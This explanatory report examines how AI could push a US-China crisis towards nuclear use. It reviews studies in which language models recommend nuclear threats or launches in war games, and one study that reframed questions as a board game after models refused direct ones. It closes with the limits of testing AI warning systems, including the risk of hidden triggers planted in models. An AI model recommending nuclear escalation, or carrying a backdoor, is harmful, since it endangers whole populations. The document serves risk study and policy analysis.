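Every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, but nuclear threats were much more common. Picking answers at random would produce a nuclear threat or strike 40 per cent of the time, so even GLM chose these options less often than chance. The two models that chose them most and the one that chose them least are all Chinese, so a model's country of origin is a poor guide to its advice.

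DeepSeek, the model that Reuters found most often in PLA tenders, was also the least consistent. On 42 per cent of the escalation questions, its five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. These questions accounted for 78 per cent of its nuclear answers. DeepSeek's high score therefore comes more from unstable answers than from a steady preference for nuclear threats.

The researchers also varied the wording of the question, adding sentences in some versions that said the country's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear answers from about 16 to 24 per cent. The rates for GPT-5.2 and GLM rose by about four percentage points, and those for the other five models did not change significantly.

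The models also gave different advice to different countries. Across all eight models, the average rate of nuclear answers was 12.3 per cent for China, 9.6 per cent for the United States and 31.1 per cent for North Korea. Some of the difference may reflect the countries' real policies. In a small sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its no-first-use policy.

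These country patterns may not carry over to other tests. In the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), an earlier study also led by Jensen, models were most likely to recommend threatening or using force when they advised the United States or Britain. That study covered force in general and the later one covered nuclear options, so the results do not contradict each other. But they show that it is risky to call a model "hawkish" towards a country based on one test.

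Two of the same models gave very different results in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026). Each of nine models advised Alpha, the only nuclear-armed country in a two-player game, on its final move after nine scripted rounds. According to the instructions, Alpha's leaders expected to win, a launch would win immediately and the other side could not retaliate. The instructions did not mention civilians.

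When Alpha was already far ahead and had no need to launch, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max still launched in all 30 English runs. Jensen and colleagues, who tested a different version of Qwen, had found that DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use less than 1 per cent of the time. A model's launch rate on one kind of question is therefore a poor guide to how it would answer another.

### Is the training text to blame?

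If most of the text about nuclear crises in a language model's training data describes threats and strikes, the model may respond to a new crisis with threats and strikes too. Payne gives this as one possible explanation for his results, since Cold War writing on strategy often treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable. He also suggests that models lack the fear that restrains human leaders, or that they simply calculate what will win. His experiment tests none of these explanations.

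A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with more text about restraint, and compare their advice. Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues all used models that had already been trained. Jensen and colleagues say they cannot explain why models differ, because companies do not disclose their training data.

Touchent came closer by changing the language. When Alpha was far ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs but never in Japanese. Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. It launched in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 per cent in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, the model often wrote about moral duty and the loss of life, though the prompt mentioned neither.

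Touchent suggests that Japanese text about nuclear weapons carries more associations with their victims. This is plausible, but Touchent could not inspect the training data, and the models' recorded reasoning almost never mentioned Hiroshima. A Claude model translated the prompts, which could have affected Claude's results, although one Gemini model also became more restrained in Japanese. Five of the nine models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, launched most of the time in every language tested. Touchent did not test Chinese, and Jensen and colleagues used only English, so neither study shows how these models would answer a PLA officer writing in Chinese.

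In the older work by Rivera and colleagues, the model that escalated most was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce more of the preferred kind. This would fit the idea that models pick up a tendency to escalate from the text they are first trained on, and that later training restrains it. But this is a single model, and one without this training may behave erratically for other reasons.

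Training text does not appear to make models favour nuclear weapons in general. When Jensen and colleagues asked whether a country should try to acquire nuclear weapons, every model advised against it at least 98.9 per cent of the time. Training text could still make models favour escalation in a crisis, because much of the published writing on crises analyses how to use threats, whereas much of the writing on the spread of nuclear weapons treats it as a danger.

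### How far the results apply to a real crisis

Payne and Touchent used invented countries, which lack the alliances, history and geography that would shape a decision over Taiwan. Jensen and colleagues used real countries but put them in generalised situations, and only one of the five answers they offered was peaceful. When they repeated a sample of the escalation questions with "none of the above" added, the models chose it 19 per cent of the time. Across all topics, the models usually used it to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them, for example by recommending diplomacy backed by pressure. Real advice would probably be less stark than a multiple-choice answer, but not necessarily more peaceful.

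Nobody's life depended on the outcome of these simulations. That is a serious objection to war games with human players, who might act differently if they were afraid, but it matters less for language models, which have no life to lose in a real crisis either. However, a request in a real crisis would be worded differently. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but Jensen and colleagues asked about real countries and received only six refusals in about 380,000 responses. It is therefore hard to predict whether a model would refuse to help a military planner.

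Developers have since replaced many of the models in these studies, and the newer versions may be more restrained or less. But DeepSeek lets users download its models, so a military unit could run the same version on its own computers for years. The unit could also train the model further on Chinese doctrine or connect it to classified documents. Jensen and colleagues warn that such changes could alter a model's behaviour and that each finished system needs its own tests.

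Sensitivity to wording makes it hard to predict what a model will do in a crisis, and it is also dangerous in itself. A few extra sentences raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear answers by half, so a model's advice could depend partly on how an anxious officer phrases the question.

### When a staff officer asks for options

If a Chinese staff officer asked a language model for options after an attack on a coastal air base, the studies suggest that the model would probably not recommend a nuclear strike unless the question made a strike look like a victory with no downside. It might well propose a nuclear threat. Its answer might also change if the officer asked again or added that the country's survival was at stake.

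This variation would let officers choose the advice they wanted. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an officer who asks the same question five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting that answer at least once. He could then present it to his commander as the model's recommendation, and automation bias could lead the commander to accept it.

The studies do not show that the officer would give more aggressive advice with the model than without it. Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the same questions, and a human staff might also include a nuclear threat in a full list of options. To find out, researchers would have to give some officers a model's advice in an exercise, give others none, and compare the two groups' decisions.

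The advice could also make officers more cautious. More than half of the answers from ERNIE and Gemini were for no escalation. A model's answer could remind an officer of the no-first-use policy, or give arguments for restraint when nobody in the room wanted to contradict a superior. To get this benefit, an officer could put the question to several models in several wordings and treat any disagreement as a warning that the answers were unreliable. He would also need to pass on every answer with the exact wording of its question, because a commander who saw only one answer would not know if others had recommended the opposite.

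## How could AI push a US-China crisis towards nuclear use?

A language model could make a nuclear crisis worse by giving bad advice. AI also changes what each side can find, hit and disable, which could bring nuclear use closer even if nobody asked a machine about nuclear weapons. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that researchers and policymakers fixate on AI launching weapons and neglect more realistic threats.

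Four chains of events are the most plausible routes from a US-China crisis to nuclear use. Better surveillance could make Chinese leaders fear that their missiles would not survive an attack. American strikes on conventional weapons could hit nuclear ones. A faster war could leave leaders less time to think, and a cyberattack could cut command links without revealing who was responsible. Each chain includes at least one unlikely step. The danger is greatest if several unfold together, because one chain can cause the unlikely step in another.

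### Fear for the second-strike force

China can deter a nuclear attack only if enough of its weapons would survive one. A "counterforce" attack aims to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent can use them. AI could help with such an attack by searching satellite images and radar data much faster than human analysts can. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States could find most of their launchers, they would have reason to disperse them earlier in a crisis, raise their alert level or adopt launch on warning.

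In *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, published in a Shanghai journal, Ding and Jiang (2025) argue that American AI threatens China's deterrent in two ways. Better surveillance would expose launch bases and submarines to a first strike, and better missile defences would stop more of the missiles that survived it.

Their evidence comes largely from American publications. It includes a 2018 Reuters report on a secret Pentagon programme to predict missile launches with AI, and a University of Missouri project that trained software to find suspected Chinese anti-aircraft missile sites in satellite images. They also write, citing a 2015 journal article, that American stealth drones drop hidden sensors, and that software uses the readings to work out where mobile missiles are based and how they patrol. None of this shows that the United States can follow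 China's nuclear launchers as they move. An anti-aircraft site usually has a recognisable layout and stays in place for some time, whereas a mobile launcher can drive away minutes after a satellite photographs it.

### Finding a launcher that can move

Suppose a satellite photographs a launcher, which then drives off at 40 kilometres an hour in an unknown direction. After *t* hours it can be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 40*t* kilometres, so the area to search is:

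π × (40*t*)² square kilometres

If analysts need 30 minutes to spot the launcher in the image, it can be anywhere within about 1,260 square kilometres, compared with about 35 square kilometres if software spots it in five minutes. Cutting the delay by a factor of six shrinks the area by a factor of 36 because the area grows with the square of the time.

This comparison exaggerates the benefit of AI, because the launcher keeps moving while a weapon is on its way. The table adds the weapon's flight time to the analysis time. The first two flight times are those used earlier for attacks on China, and the third is for a cruise missile that flies 800 kilometres in an hour.

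| Weapon | Travel time | Search area after 30-minute analysis | Search area after 5-minute analysis | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone already overhead | 0 min | 1,260 sq km | 35 sq km | 36 times |
| Submarine missile | 15 min | 2,830 sq km | 560 sq km | 5.1 times |
| ICBM | 32 min | 5,370 sq km | 1,910 sq km | 2.8 times |
| Cruise missile | 60 min | 11,310 sq km | 5,900 sq km | 1.9 times |

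An attacker could try to cover the whole area with nuclear explosions. If each warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres, it covers about 28 square kilometres. An attacker using submarine missiles would then need at least 100 warheads per launcher with slow analysis, or at least 20 with fast analysis. Destroying 100 dispersed launchers would take at least 10,000 warheads with slow analysis and 2,000 with fast analysis. The United States has about 3,700, many of them in storage. Faster analysis would therefore make an otherwise impossible attack possible in theory, but the attack would use more than half of the American stockpile.

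A drone circling over the launcher, or a missile that could be redirected in flight, would largely avoid the problem of travel time. But the drone would have to survive Chinese air defences, possibly for hours, and the missile would need a constant supply of fresh images.

A heavy launcher cannot cross most open country, so the attacker's software could ignore much of the circle and search only the roads and bridges that would bear the launcher's weight. Winding roads also keep the launcher closer to its starting point than the calculation assumes.

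Tunnels help China more, because a launcher that reaches one five minutes after a satellite has photographed it disappears from view and may come out of a different exit hours later. Cloud also blocks ordinary cameras. Radar satellites can see through it, but their images are harder to interpret, so a decoy is more likely to pass for a launcher. If an hour passes between usable images, the launcher can be anywhere within about 5,030 square kilometres. AI can analyse each image faster, but that doesn't shorten the wait for a satellite to pass overhead.

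Ordinary traffic also makes launchers harder to identify. Suppose a region contains 10 launchers and 5,000 heavy lorries, and a program recognises 95 per cent of the launchers but mistakes 1 per cent of the lorries for launchers. It would flag about 60 vehicles, of which only one in six would be a launcher. If China also deployed four convincing decoys for every launcher, the attacker would have another 40 vehicles to check or destroy.

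The United States would also need to find and destroy almost every launcher. If it had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the attempts were independent, there would still be a 63 per cent chance that at least one survived. At 90 per cent, an average of ten would survive. American missile defences might stop a handful of missiles, which is why Ding and Jiang worry about surveillance and missile defence together. But a president who ordered the attack would risk losing several cities if either failed.

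### The Chinese debate on drones, silos and the sea

Some Chinese military writers think drones could overcome these obstacles. A review by Richter for the Jamestown Foundation describes a 2021 commentary in *PLA Daily* which warned that drone swarms could get through layered air defences and destroy China's ability to retaliate. This would give the attacker "unilaterally assured destruction", the ability to destroy its opponent without being destroyed in return. The swarms might attack missile launchers, command links or the early-warning system.

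Other Chinese experts reply that a drone with a conventional warhead can't destroy a reinforced silo, and that drones have a shorter range than ballistic missiles. They also doubt that drones could hunt down launchers in mountain caves or submarines in vast oceans. Richter takes these objections from a 2020 article in the Beijing-based *Journal of International Studies*. This is probably *The Impact of AI Technology on the Form of War and Its Strategic Significance* (Jia and Wang, 2020), which appeared in that journal. Jia and Wang concluded that AI would strengthen the conventional deterrence of great powers without affecting the stability that rests on nuclear weapons.

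Drones and image analysis have improved a great deal since 2020, which weakens the argument about caves and remote terrain. The argument about silos has weakened less, because AI does not make a small explosive charge more powerful. The United States does not need AI to find the silos, which appear in commercial satellite images, or to destroy many of them with nuclear warheads.

The debate about submarines is more evenly balanced. Chinese analysts have suggested placing large numbers of cheap underwater drones at choke points, the narrow waters that submarines must pass through to reach their patrol areas. A drone that detected a submarine there could try to follow it. The analysts discuss using this method against American submarines, but the United States could also use it against China's submarines, which are fewer and, according to one Beijing scholar, perform worse than those of other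 nuclear powers.

The choke point matters because a submarine is extremely hard to find again once its trackers lose it. Moving at 10 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within about 181,000 square kilometres after a day. The sceptics think nobody could deploy enough drones to search such areas. They are probably right about the open ocean, but China has only six missile submarines, so losing even two near port would matter.

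The evidence favours those who doubt that the United States could disarm China. SIPRI judges that key parts of technologically advanced states' second-strike forces will probably remain survivable in the near term, even with advances in AI, and that large and varied arsenals will be safer than small ones. China's arsenal is becoming larger and more varied. SIPRI thinks the build-up is probably in part a response to American conventional weapons, which Beijing expects to become more autonomous.

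Chinese leaders may fear American AI more than the public evidence warrants, because they cannot inspect the software and a secret system might work better than that evidence suggests. Yuan reports that distrust and uncertainty about intentions could drive an arms race in military AI even if neither country planned to strike first.

Zhang Gaosheng, a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, argued in an April 2025 article summarised by Richter that building AI into NC3 would itself raise the risk of escalation, partly through miscalculation and weaknesses in the systems. Hiding the missiles would not remove this danger. If Zhang is right, Chinese leaders who gave AI a larger role in their own command system in response to American surveillance could create a new risk of escalation.

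The weakest step in this first chain of events is the one from fearing a disarming strike to launching nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders who fear for their launchers can disperse them into the mountains, which makes a disarming strike harder and gives the leaders less reason to hurry. Earlier Chinese leaders also had a much smaller and more vulnerable force for decades without adopting a policy of early launch. Dispersal would fail to reassure today's leaders only if they believed the United States could track the launchers to their hiding places.

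### When a conventional strike hits nuclear forces

Entanglement means nuclear and conventional forces share bases, missiles, sensors or command links, so an attack on one may look like an attack on the other. The DF-26 missile is the clearest Chinese case because it can carry either kind of warhead and China has an estimated three DF-26 launchers for each nuclear one.

American commanders in a war over Taiwan would want to destroy DF-26 launchers to protect their ships and air bases. AI could help them find many more launchers in the first few days. But an image of a launcher does not show which warhead the missile carries, or whether the unit also trains for nuclear missions. If one launcher in three had a nuclear role and American forces could not tell which ones, an attack on five launchers would have an 87 per cent chance of hitting at least one with a nuclear role.

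Chinese leaders would know which launchers they had lost, but they could not be sure whether the Americans had meant to protect an aircraft carrier or to begin a campaign against China's nuclear force. AI would not help them much in judging this. SIPRI notes that AI may fail when it has to infer intentions from actions, and Ding and Jiang doubt that it could reliably distinguish a conventional attack from one aimed at nuclear facilities.

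Command links create the same problem. If American missiles destroyed a joint command post to stop attacks on ships, and the post also handled nuclear warning data, leaders in Beijing could lose some of their ability to detect a nuclear attack.

American conventional and nuclear forces are entangled too, because the United States uses the same early-warning satellites to detect both kinds of attack. Data from these satellites can also trigger missile defences. Yuan writes that Chinese thinking about entanglement considers the benefits and risks of striking dual-use American satellites first in a regional war. China might intend such a strike to protect its conventional missiles, but American officers might see it as an attempt to blind them before a nuclear attack.

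Russia's recent experience suggests that a nuclear-armed state can absorb such attacks without using nuclear weapons. According to SIPRI, Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones to strike Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia revised its nuclear doctrine in 2024 to put more emphasis on attacks from the air, explicitly including drones, but it did not respond to the strikes with nuclear weapons. This is encouraging, but Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and could not have followed its strikes with an attempt to destroy the rest of Russia's arsenal, whereas the United States could attempt this against China.

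A nuclear response to a partial loss is the least likely step in this chain. Destroying some DF-26 launchers would leave China's ICBMs untouched, and if the DF-26s' nuclear warheads were in storage, the strike might not destroy any of them. Even if the strike released China from its no-first-use promise, as officials have privately suggested it might, that would not be a reason to use nuclear weapons, which would invite American retaliation. A nuclear response becomes more plausible if the losses continue and Chinese leaders begin to fear for their ICBMs.

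### A war too fast for its leaders

AI could also leave leaders less time by speeding up a conventional war. Ding and Jiang cite a 2020 report that a team at Carnegie Mellon University, working closely with the US military, had used satellites, existing networks and AI to cut decision time from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. If leaders reviewed the war every six hours, a targeting team handling one decision at a time could make 1,080 decisions between reviews instead of 18.

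The number of strikes would rise by much less, because aircraft still have to fly and crews have to reload. Even so, commanders could hit a whole group of missile bases before anyone in Washington had considered how Beijing would interpret the strikes. Chinese leaders might receive the first damage report when several more strikes were already on their way.

Speed also encourages commanders to leave more of the decision to software. Ding and Jiang point to Lavender, an Israeli AI system that identified suspected targets in Gaza. Its operators said they did little more than approve its output. Ding and Jiang expect commanders in a nuclear crisis to hand over some authority in the same way, even if a human keeps the final decision to launch.

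A faster war could also bring one side close to defeat within days. *Intelligent Weapons* (Huang, 2020) argues that a state facing defeat in an AI-driven war could use tactical nuclear weapons to regain the initiative in part of the battlefield. Huang also thinks that the country with better AI would be more inclined to use or threaten strategic nuclear weapons to gain an overall advantage. He does not limit this argument to one country, and either side might be losing in a war over Taiwan.

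However, a fast conventional war does not by itself force a quick nuclear decision. If China's second-strike force is safe, its leaders can lose ships and air bases by the hour and still take days to consider nuclear use. Jiang (2025), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, reports that some Chinese experts think a no-first-use policy solves the problem of time pressure and simplifies NC3. SIPRI similarly argues that countries that store their warheads separately have more time to discover a mistake, because they take longer to launch.

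These protections depend on China's current practice. If China keeps more armed missiles in its silos and adopts launch on warning, a fast war would become much more dangerous. Leaders who had already spent days struggling to keep up would then have only minutes to decide how to respond to a report of incoming missiles.

### An attack on the command network

Evidence from 2026 leaves little doubt that AI agents can find and exploit flaws in ordinary computer networks with little human help. It does not show that they could break into a closed military network, and no public evidence shows that an AI-enabled attack has disabled any country's NC3. Jiang calls traditional defences completely inadequate against AI agents. This may be true of many commercial networks, but a nuclear command system can use separate cables, simple equipment and radios that do not depend on the internet. Its defenders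 can also use AI to find flaws before an attacker does.

The network is probably weaker at its edges. Jiang notes that an intruder might reach nuclear command systems through satellites or ground stations. Some of this equipment also serves conventional forces, so American cyber operators might have a reason to attack it in a conventional war.

Chinese analysts already suspect the United States of preparing for such attacks. Jiang describes the American "left-of-launch" strategy of stopping an enemy's missiles before launch by disabling them or cutting their command links, including through cyber operations. Other Chinese experts cite the Bush and Obama administrations' efforts to sabotage North Korea's nuclear weapons programme with cyberattacks. In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security said it had evidence of American cyberattacks since 2022 on the National Time Service Center,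 which maintains the country's standard time. The United States has also accused China of several hacking campaigns.

This history would make an intrusion hard to interpret in a crisis. Reading messages on a network and blocking them may require the same access. If Chinese engineers found an intruder in a command system, they might not be able to tell whether the aim was spying or sabotage until messages stopped getting through.

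AI could also make it harder to identify the attacker. Malicious software that rewrites its own code leaves fewer consistent clues. Richter reports a Chinese concern that third parties or terrorists could use AI-enabled intrusions to set nuclear powers against each other. Liu and Li (2024), in *The AI Trend in US Military Strategy and Its Effects*, argue that AI weakens nuclear deterrence because it is hard to trace and spreads easily. A country can't deter attackers it is unable to identify, and it might retaliate against the wrong party.

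Electronic attacks on satellites pose a similar problem. Jiang fears that American forces could use jamming or lasers for "probing attacks" in a crisis, because the effects are reversible and hard to attribute. An operator might see a satellite fail for ten minutes and then recover, and be unable to tell whether an enemy had tested a weapon or the equipment had malfunctioned.

In China, a broken command link would be more likely to prevent a launch than to cause one, because crews need an order to fire. A cyberattack would also have to defeat all of the Rocket Force's backup links to cut the leadership off from those crews.

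The danger begins while communications still work, because leaders who expect to lose contact with their forces may send orders before they have confirmed an attack, or give commanders the advance authority they have always withheld. Launch on warning would add to this pressure by leaving even less time to identify the attacker.

### An illustration: the fourth day of a war over Taiwan

This scenario is hypothetical, not a forecast. Chinese missiles have damaged two American air bases, and an American aircraft carrier is coming within range of the DF-26. Software that combines satellite and drone images finds 12 launchers in an afternoon. American missiles destroy nine of them. The American commander didn't know that three of those nine belonged to a brigade that also trains for nuclear missions.

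The Central Military Commission learns of the losses an hour later. Its members had expected the Americans to find one or two launchers a day. They order the mobile ICBMs out of their garages and tell special units to bring up the warheads. This is a sensible precaution because the missiles will be much harder to destroy in the mountains.

An American program flags the convoys within minutes, though the commission had assumed that dispersed launchers would be safe. Officials in Washington cannot tell whether China is protecting its missiles or preparing to fire them, so they put bombers on alert and send stealth drones to follow the convoys. A Chinese radar crew detects one of the drones above a mountain road.

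That night, a ground station that receives data from the warning satellites shuts down, and an excavator cuts a cable to one of the missile bases. Officers can still reach the base by radio, but the commission can no longer see part of the western Pacific. Engineers find malicious code at the ground station. It came from a criminal gang that wanted a ransom and didn't know what the station was for, but establishing that will take days.

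Its members now know that American forces have destroyed nuclear-capable launchers, are following the ICBMs and may have attacked the warning system. They conclude that the United States is preparing a disarming strike. In fact, the American commander was trying to protect a carrier, and Washington sent the drones because it was worried about the convoys.

A staff officer estimates that the Americans will have located half of the mobile ICBMs by morning. His estimate assumes that every vehicle the drones follow is a real launcher, although a third of them are decoys. One member of the commission wants to wait, because even half of the force could retaliate after an attack. Another wants to call Washington. A third member proposes ordering the silo crews to fire as soon as the remaining sensors report incoming missiles, without waiting for confirmation. If the commission agrees, a single false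 alarm could start a nuclear war.

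## Why are AI systems for nuclear forces so hard to build and test?

If Chinese leaders ever let silo crews fire on a warning alone, they would need to know how rarely the warning system makes mistakes. Engineers would struggle to establish this for any system that relies on machine learning. They have no recordings of a nuclear missile attack to train it on, they must connect it to equipment built in different decades, and they may need centuries of real-world trials to show that it almost never fails. No Chinese engineering document on testing AI for nuclear forces appears to be public, so this section relies on American reports, Chinese academic writing and the mathematics of testing.

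### Learning about an attack that has never happened

Developers have to train a warning model on substitutes for a real attack. Satellites can record hundreds of space launches a year and far fewer missile tests. The United States, for example, test-fires a few Minuteman missiles each year from the California coast, usually one at a time and westwards over the Pacific. In an attack on China, hundreds of missiles might rise within minutes from fields in Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming and head north over the Arctic.

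A model can learn misleading patterns from such recordings. If every Minuteman in its training data was launched alone from California, the model might use the location, or the absence of other missiles, to help identify a Minuteman. Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, can make its results unreliable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report on a workshop of nuclear and AI specialists, lists distribution shift among the well-known weaknesses of AI, along with the need for vast amounts of data.

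Engineers can fill some of the gap with simulation. They understand the physics of rocket exhaust well enough to generate thousands of artificial attacks, varying the number of missiles, the weather and the viewing angle. Some Chinese researchers favour this approach. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) includes a translated proposal to create many combat scenarios with heavy enemy interference, so that an AI system could learn to recognise targets at different distances and angles and against different backgrounds. The proposal is about intercepting and striking targets, but a warning model would need the same kind of training.

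A simulation contains only what its designers thought of. A team that had never considered sunlight reflecting off high clouds at a particular angle would not have simulated the conditions that caused the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Designers would also have to guess how their sensors would behave during a nuclear war. The last nuclear test in the atmosphere was China's own, in 1980, so nobody has measured how today's satellites and radars perform while warheads are exploding.

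Military exercises are another source of data, especially for software that predicts an enemy's next move. But in 2019 Kania noted that the Chinese air force had tended to hold highly scripted exercises. A model trained on these would learn to predict scripted moves, which may differ from what a real enemy would do.

One Chinese writer, cited in Richter's review for the Jamestown Foundation, argues that the nuclear field offers few relevant data points and limited access to them, so AI models are likely to produce unreliable results. Another, translated by Su and Yuan, hopes that an intelligent command system could draw knowledge from a handful of events, or even from one. Existing methods for learning from a few examples usually start with a model already trained on a large amount of related data. These methods reduce the number of examples engineers need for training, but engineers still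 need as many for testing. Without those, they can't tell how often a model that has learned from one event will be right about the next.

Data is much less scarce for routine work. Pumps and antennas fail often enough to provide plenty of examples, and the weapons laboratories have decades of data on ageing warheads. Participants in the 2025 workshop concluded that AI was most useful where the stakes were low, real data was available, success was easy to measure and people could supervise the results. Missile warning meets few of these conditions.

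### Connecting old and new equipment

Integration is particularly difficult in the United States. American NC3 consists of more than 200 separate programmes, and the US Air Force alone owns over 100 of the systems, according to Shanahan. Hays (2026) writes in *On the Precipice* that many of the components were built with analogue technology, which engineers are only now replacing with digital equipment. Until 2019, one system that coordinated American nuclear forces used eight-inch floppy disks. Participants in the workshop thought much of the American system was too old to support AI immediately.

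China has less old equipment to work around. In 2019, Kania wrote that China was still building its early-warning network and would have to create new command links for its submarines and bombers. Its engineers can therefore agree on common data formats before they install the machines. But according to Cunningham, all of the missile force's units had an automated command network by about 1998, and some of that equipment may still be in use.

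Data formats matter because different sensors describe the same missile differently. An infrared satellite records the brightness of points in an image, while a radar measures distance, direction and speed. A program that combines these data has to convert them to the same coordinates and the same clock. An ICBM travels at about seven kilometres a second when its engines shut down. If the two sensors' clocks differ by one second, the program will put the missile in two places about seven kilometres apart, and might count it as two missiles. One of the Chinese papers that Su and Yuan translate lists a uniform, standard representation of data first among the benefits of an intelligent command system.

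Militaries also isolate their nuclear networks to keep intruders out. In 2019, Kania knew of no Chinese nuclear units that had joined the integrated command platform, which connects the services for joint operations, although she thought some of the underlying systems depended on one another. Isolation is a valuable safeguard, but it makes AI harder to maintain because engineers cannot monitor the model from outside or correct it quickly. Someone has to carry each update into the facility and check it for tampering. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), based on a later roundtable, suggests that governments may need new ways for operators, testers and developers to work together securely on such systems.

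### Chips that can survive

A satellite that analyses its images on board has less data to send to the ground, but radiation in space gradually damages computer chips and can flip single bits in their memory. In a standard 32-bit number, one flipped bit can turn 0.5 into about 170 trillion trillion trillion. If that number is one of a neural network's learned values, the network's output may become meaningless.

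Engineers can use memory that corrects its own errors, or run three copies of a program and accept the answer that at least two give. Both methods use extra power or computing capacity. Manufacturers also make chips that resist radiation, but these are usually far less advanced than commercial ones. NASA's Perseverance rover, launched to Mars in 2020, runs on a hardened version of a processor from 1997.

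China could avoid much of this by analysing the images on the ground, where ordinary chips work well, but it would then depend on a link that could carry large amounts of data without interruption. To keep the computers working after the first nuclear explosions, engineers would also have to shield them from the electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy that can destroy electronics.

Export controls are a problem for China in particular. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times, and it has restricted exports of radiation-hardened chips for much longer. The controls probably have little effect on early warning, because a program that classifies patches of infrared light can be compact and China makes its own hardened chips. They could do more to slow work on language models for command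 posts or on very large simulations, because both need many advanced processors.

Chinese engineers would also have a security reason to avoid foreign chips in a nuclear system, since a supplier could hide a fault in them. Hays raises the same concern about American supply chains.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose that engineers want to show that a warning model makes fewer than one serious error in every 100,000 signals. They test it *n* times and it never fails. If its true chance of failure in each trial is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of this perfect record is:

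(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After *n* independent trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that a model's failure rate is below about 3 in *n*. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. To show that a model fails less than once in 100,000 trials, engineers therefore need about 300,000 trials without a failure. A model with a failure rate of one in 100,000 would still have a 5 per cent chance of passing this test.

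| Failure rate to be ruled out | Trials needed without a failure | Time at one trial a day | Time at 100 trials a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 months | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8 years | 1 month |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 82 years | 10 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 821 years | 8 years |

Even one error in 100,000 may be too many. A system that examined 100 signals a day would then make a mistake about every three years. That is roughly as often as the single sensor in the earlier example, and only 9 per cent of that sensor's alarms were real.

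The table also assumes that trials are independent, but real signals often are not. A hundred flashes from the same bank of cloud on one afternoon are closer to one trial than to a hundred. If the model fails once, engineers need about 474,000 trials in total to support the same claim. If they fix the fault, they have a new model and must start counting again.

Peacetime recordings can be used to test for false alarms, because satellites see harmless flashes every day, but there is no similar supply of attacks for testing how often a system misses one. If China's satellites had detected 60 foreign missile tests in a row, the rule of three would show only that they missed fewer than 5 per cent of launches. That result would apply only to single missiles on test flights.

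A computer can run 300,000 simulated attacks fairly quickly, but these don't test the model on conditions that the simulation leaves out. Suppose one real case in 1,000 involves such conditions, for example an unusual reflection. The model might fail in all of those cases, so even after 300,000 simulated trials without a failure, engineers could rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 990, and more trials would hardly lower that limit. They would also need to know how often the omitted conditions occur, which is difficult to estimate for conditions that nobody has thought of.

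The rule does not cover sabotage either. It applies only to cases like those tested, whereas an enemy would look for a case the testers missed, or plant a hidden trigger in the model, as the 2025 Federation of American Scientists report warns.

### A fault that investigators could explain

When a system could kill people, engineers usually study its design to find out why it might fail, as well as running trials. A Patriot failure 12 years before the friendly-fire shootdowns in Iraq shows how much studying a design can reveal.

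On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery had failed to intercept it. The GAO traced the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time. The computer counted in tenths of a second, but the binary number it used for a tenth was slightly wrong, so the error grew the longer the system ran. After about 100 hours of running continuously, the clock was off by a third of a second, so the radar looked for the Scud in the wrong place.

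The US Army designed the Patriot to defend against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles, and expected crews to run it for only a few hours before moving. In Saudi Arabia, crews left it running for days. Israel had warned two weeks before the attack that the system lost accuracy after running for eight hours, but the corrected software didn't reach Dhahran until the day after the attack.

The Patriot case shows that software without machine learning can also fail when people use it in unexpected conditions. But the GAO could identify the faulty calculation, work out how fast the error grew and explain why the correction would fix it. Investigators could seldom diagnose a neural network's failure so precisely.

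### Why opaque models are hard to certify

Engineers typically certify ordinary safety-critical software by linking each requirement to the code that fulfils it and testing every branch of that code. A neural network multiplies the values in an image by thousands or millions of learned numbers, and nearly every image passes through the same calculations, so no particular line of code distinguishes sunlight from a missile. Testing every line therefore reveals little about how the network will classify a new image. Engineers can't test every possible image either, because even a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible versions.

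Some tools can partly explain a model's output. A program can highlight the pixels that most affected the result, which might show engineers that the model was responding to the edge of a cloud. For small networks, mathematicians can sometimes prove that a slight change in brightness will not alter the answer. These methods are worth using, but they cannot show that a model will respond correctly to an event unlike anything in its training data.

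Hays recommends systems that reason in clear, sequential steps, and independent audits in which specialists try to make the systems fail. He acknowledges that more capable models are harder to explain. Companies' trade secrets and excessive secrecy between military departments can also keep auditors from seeing what they need.

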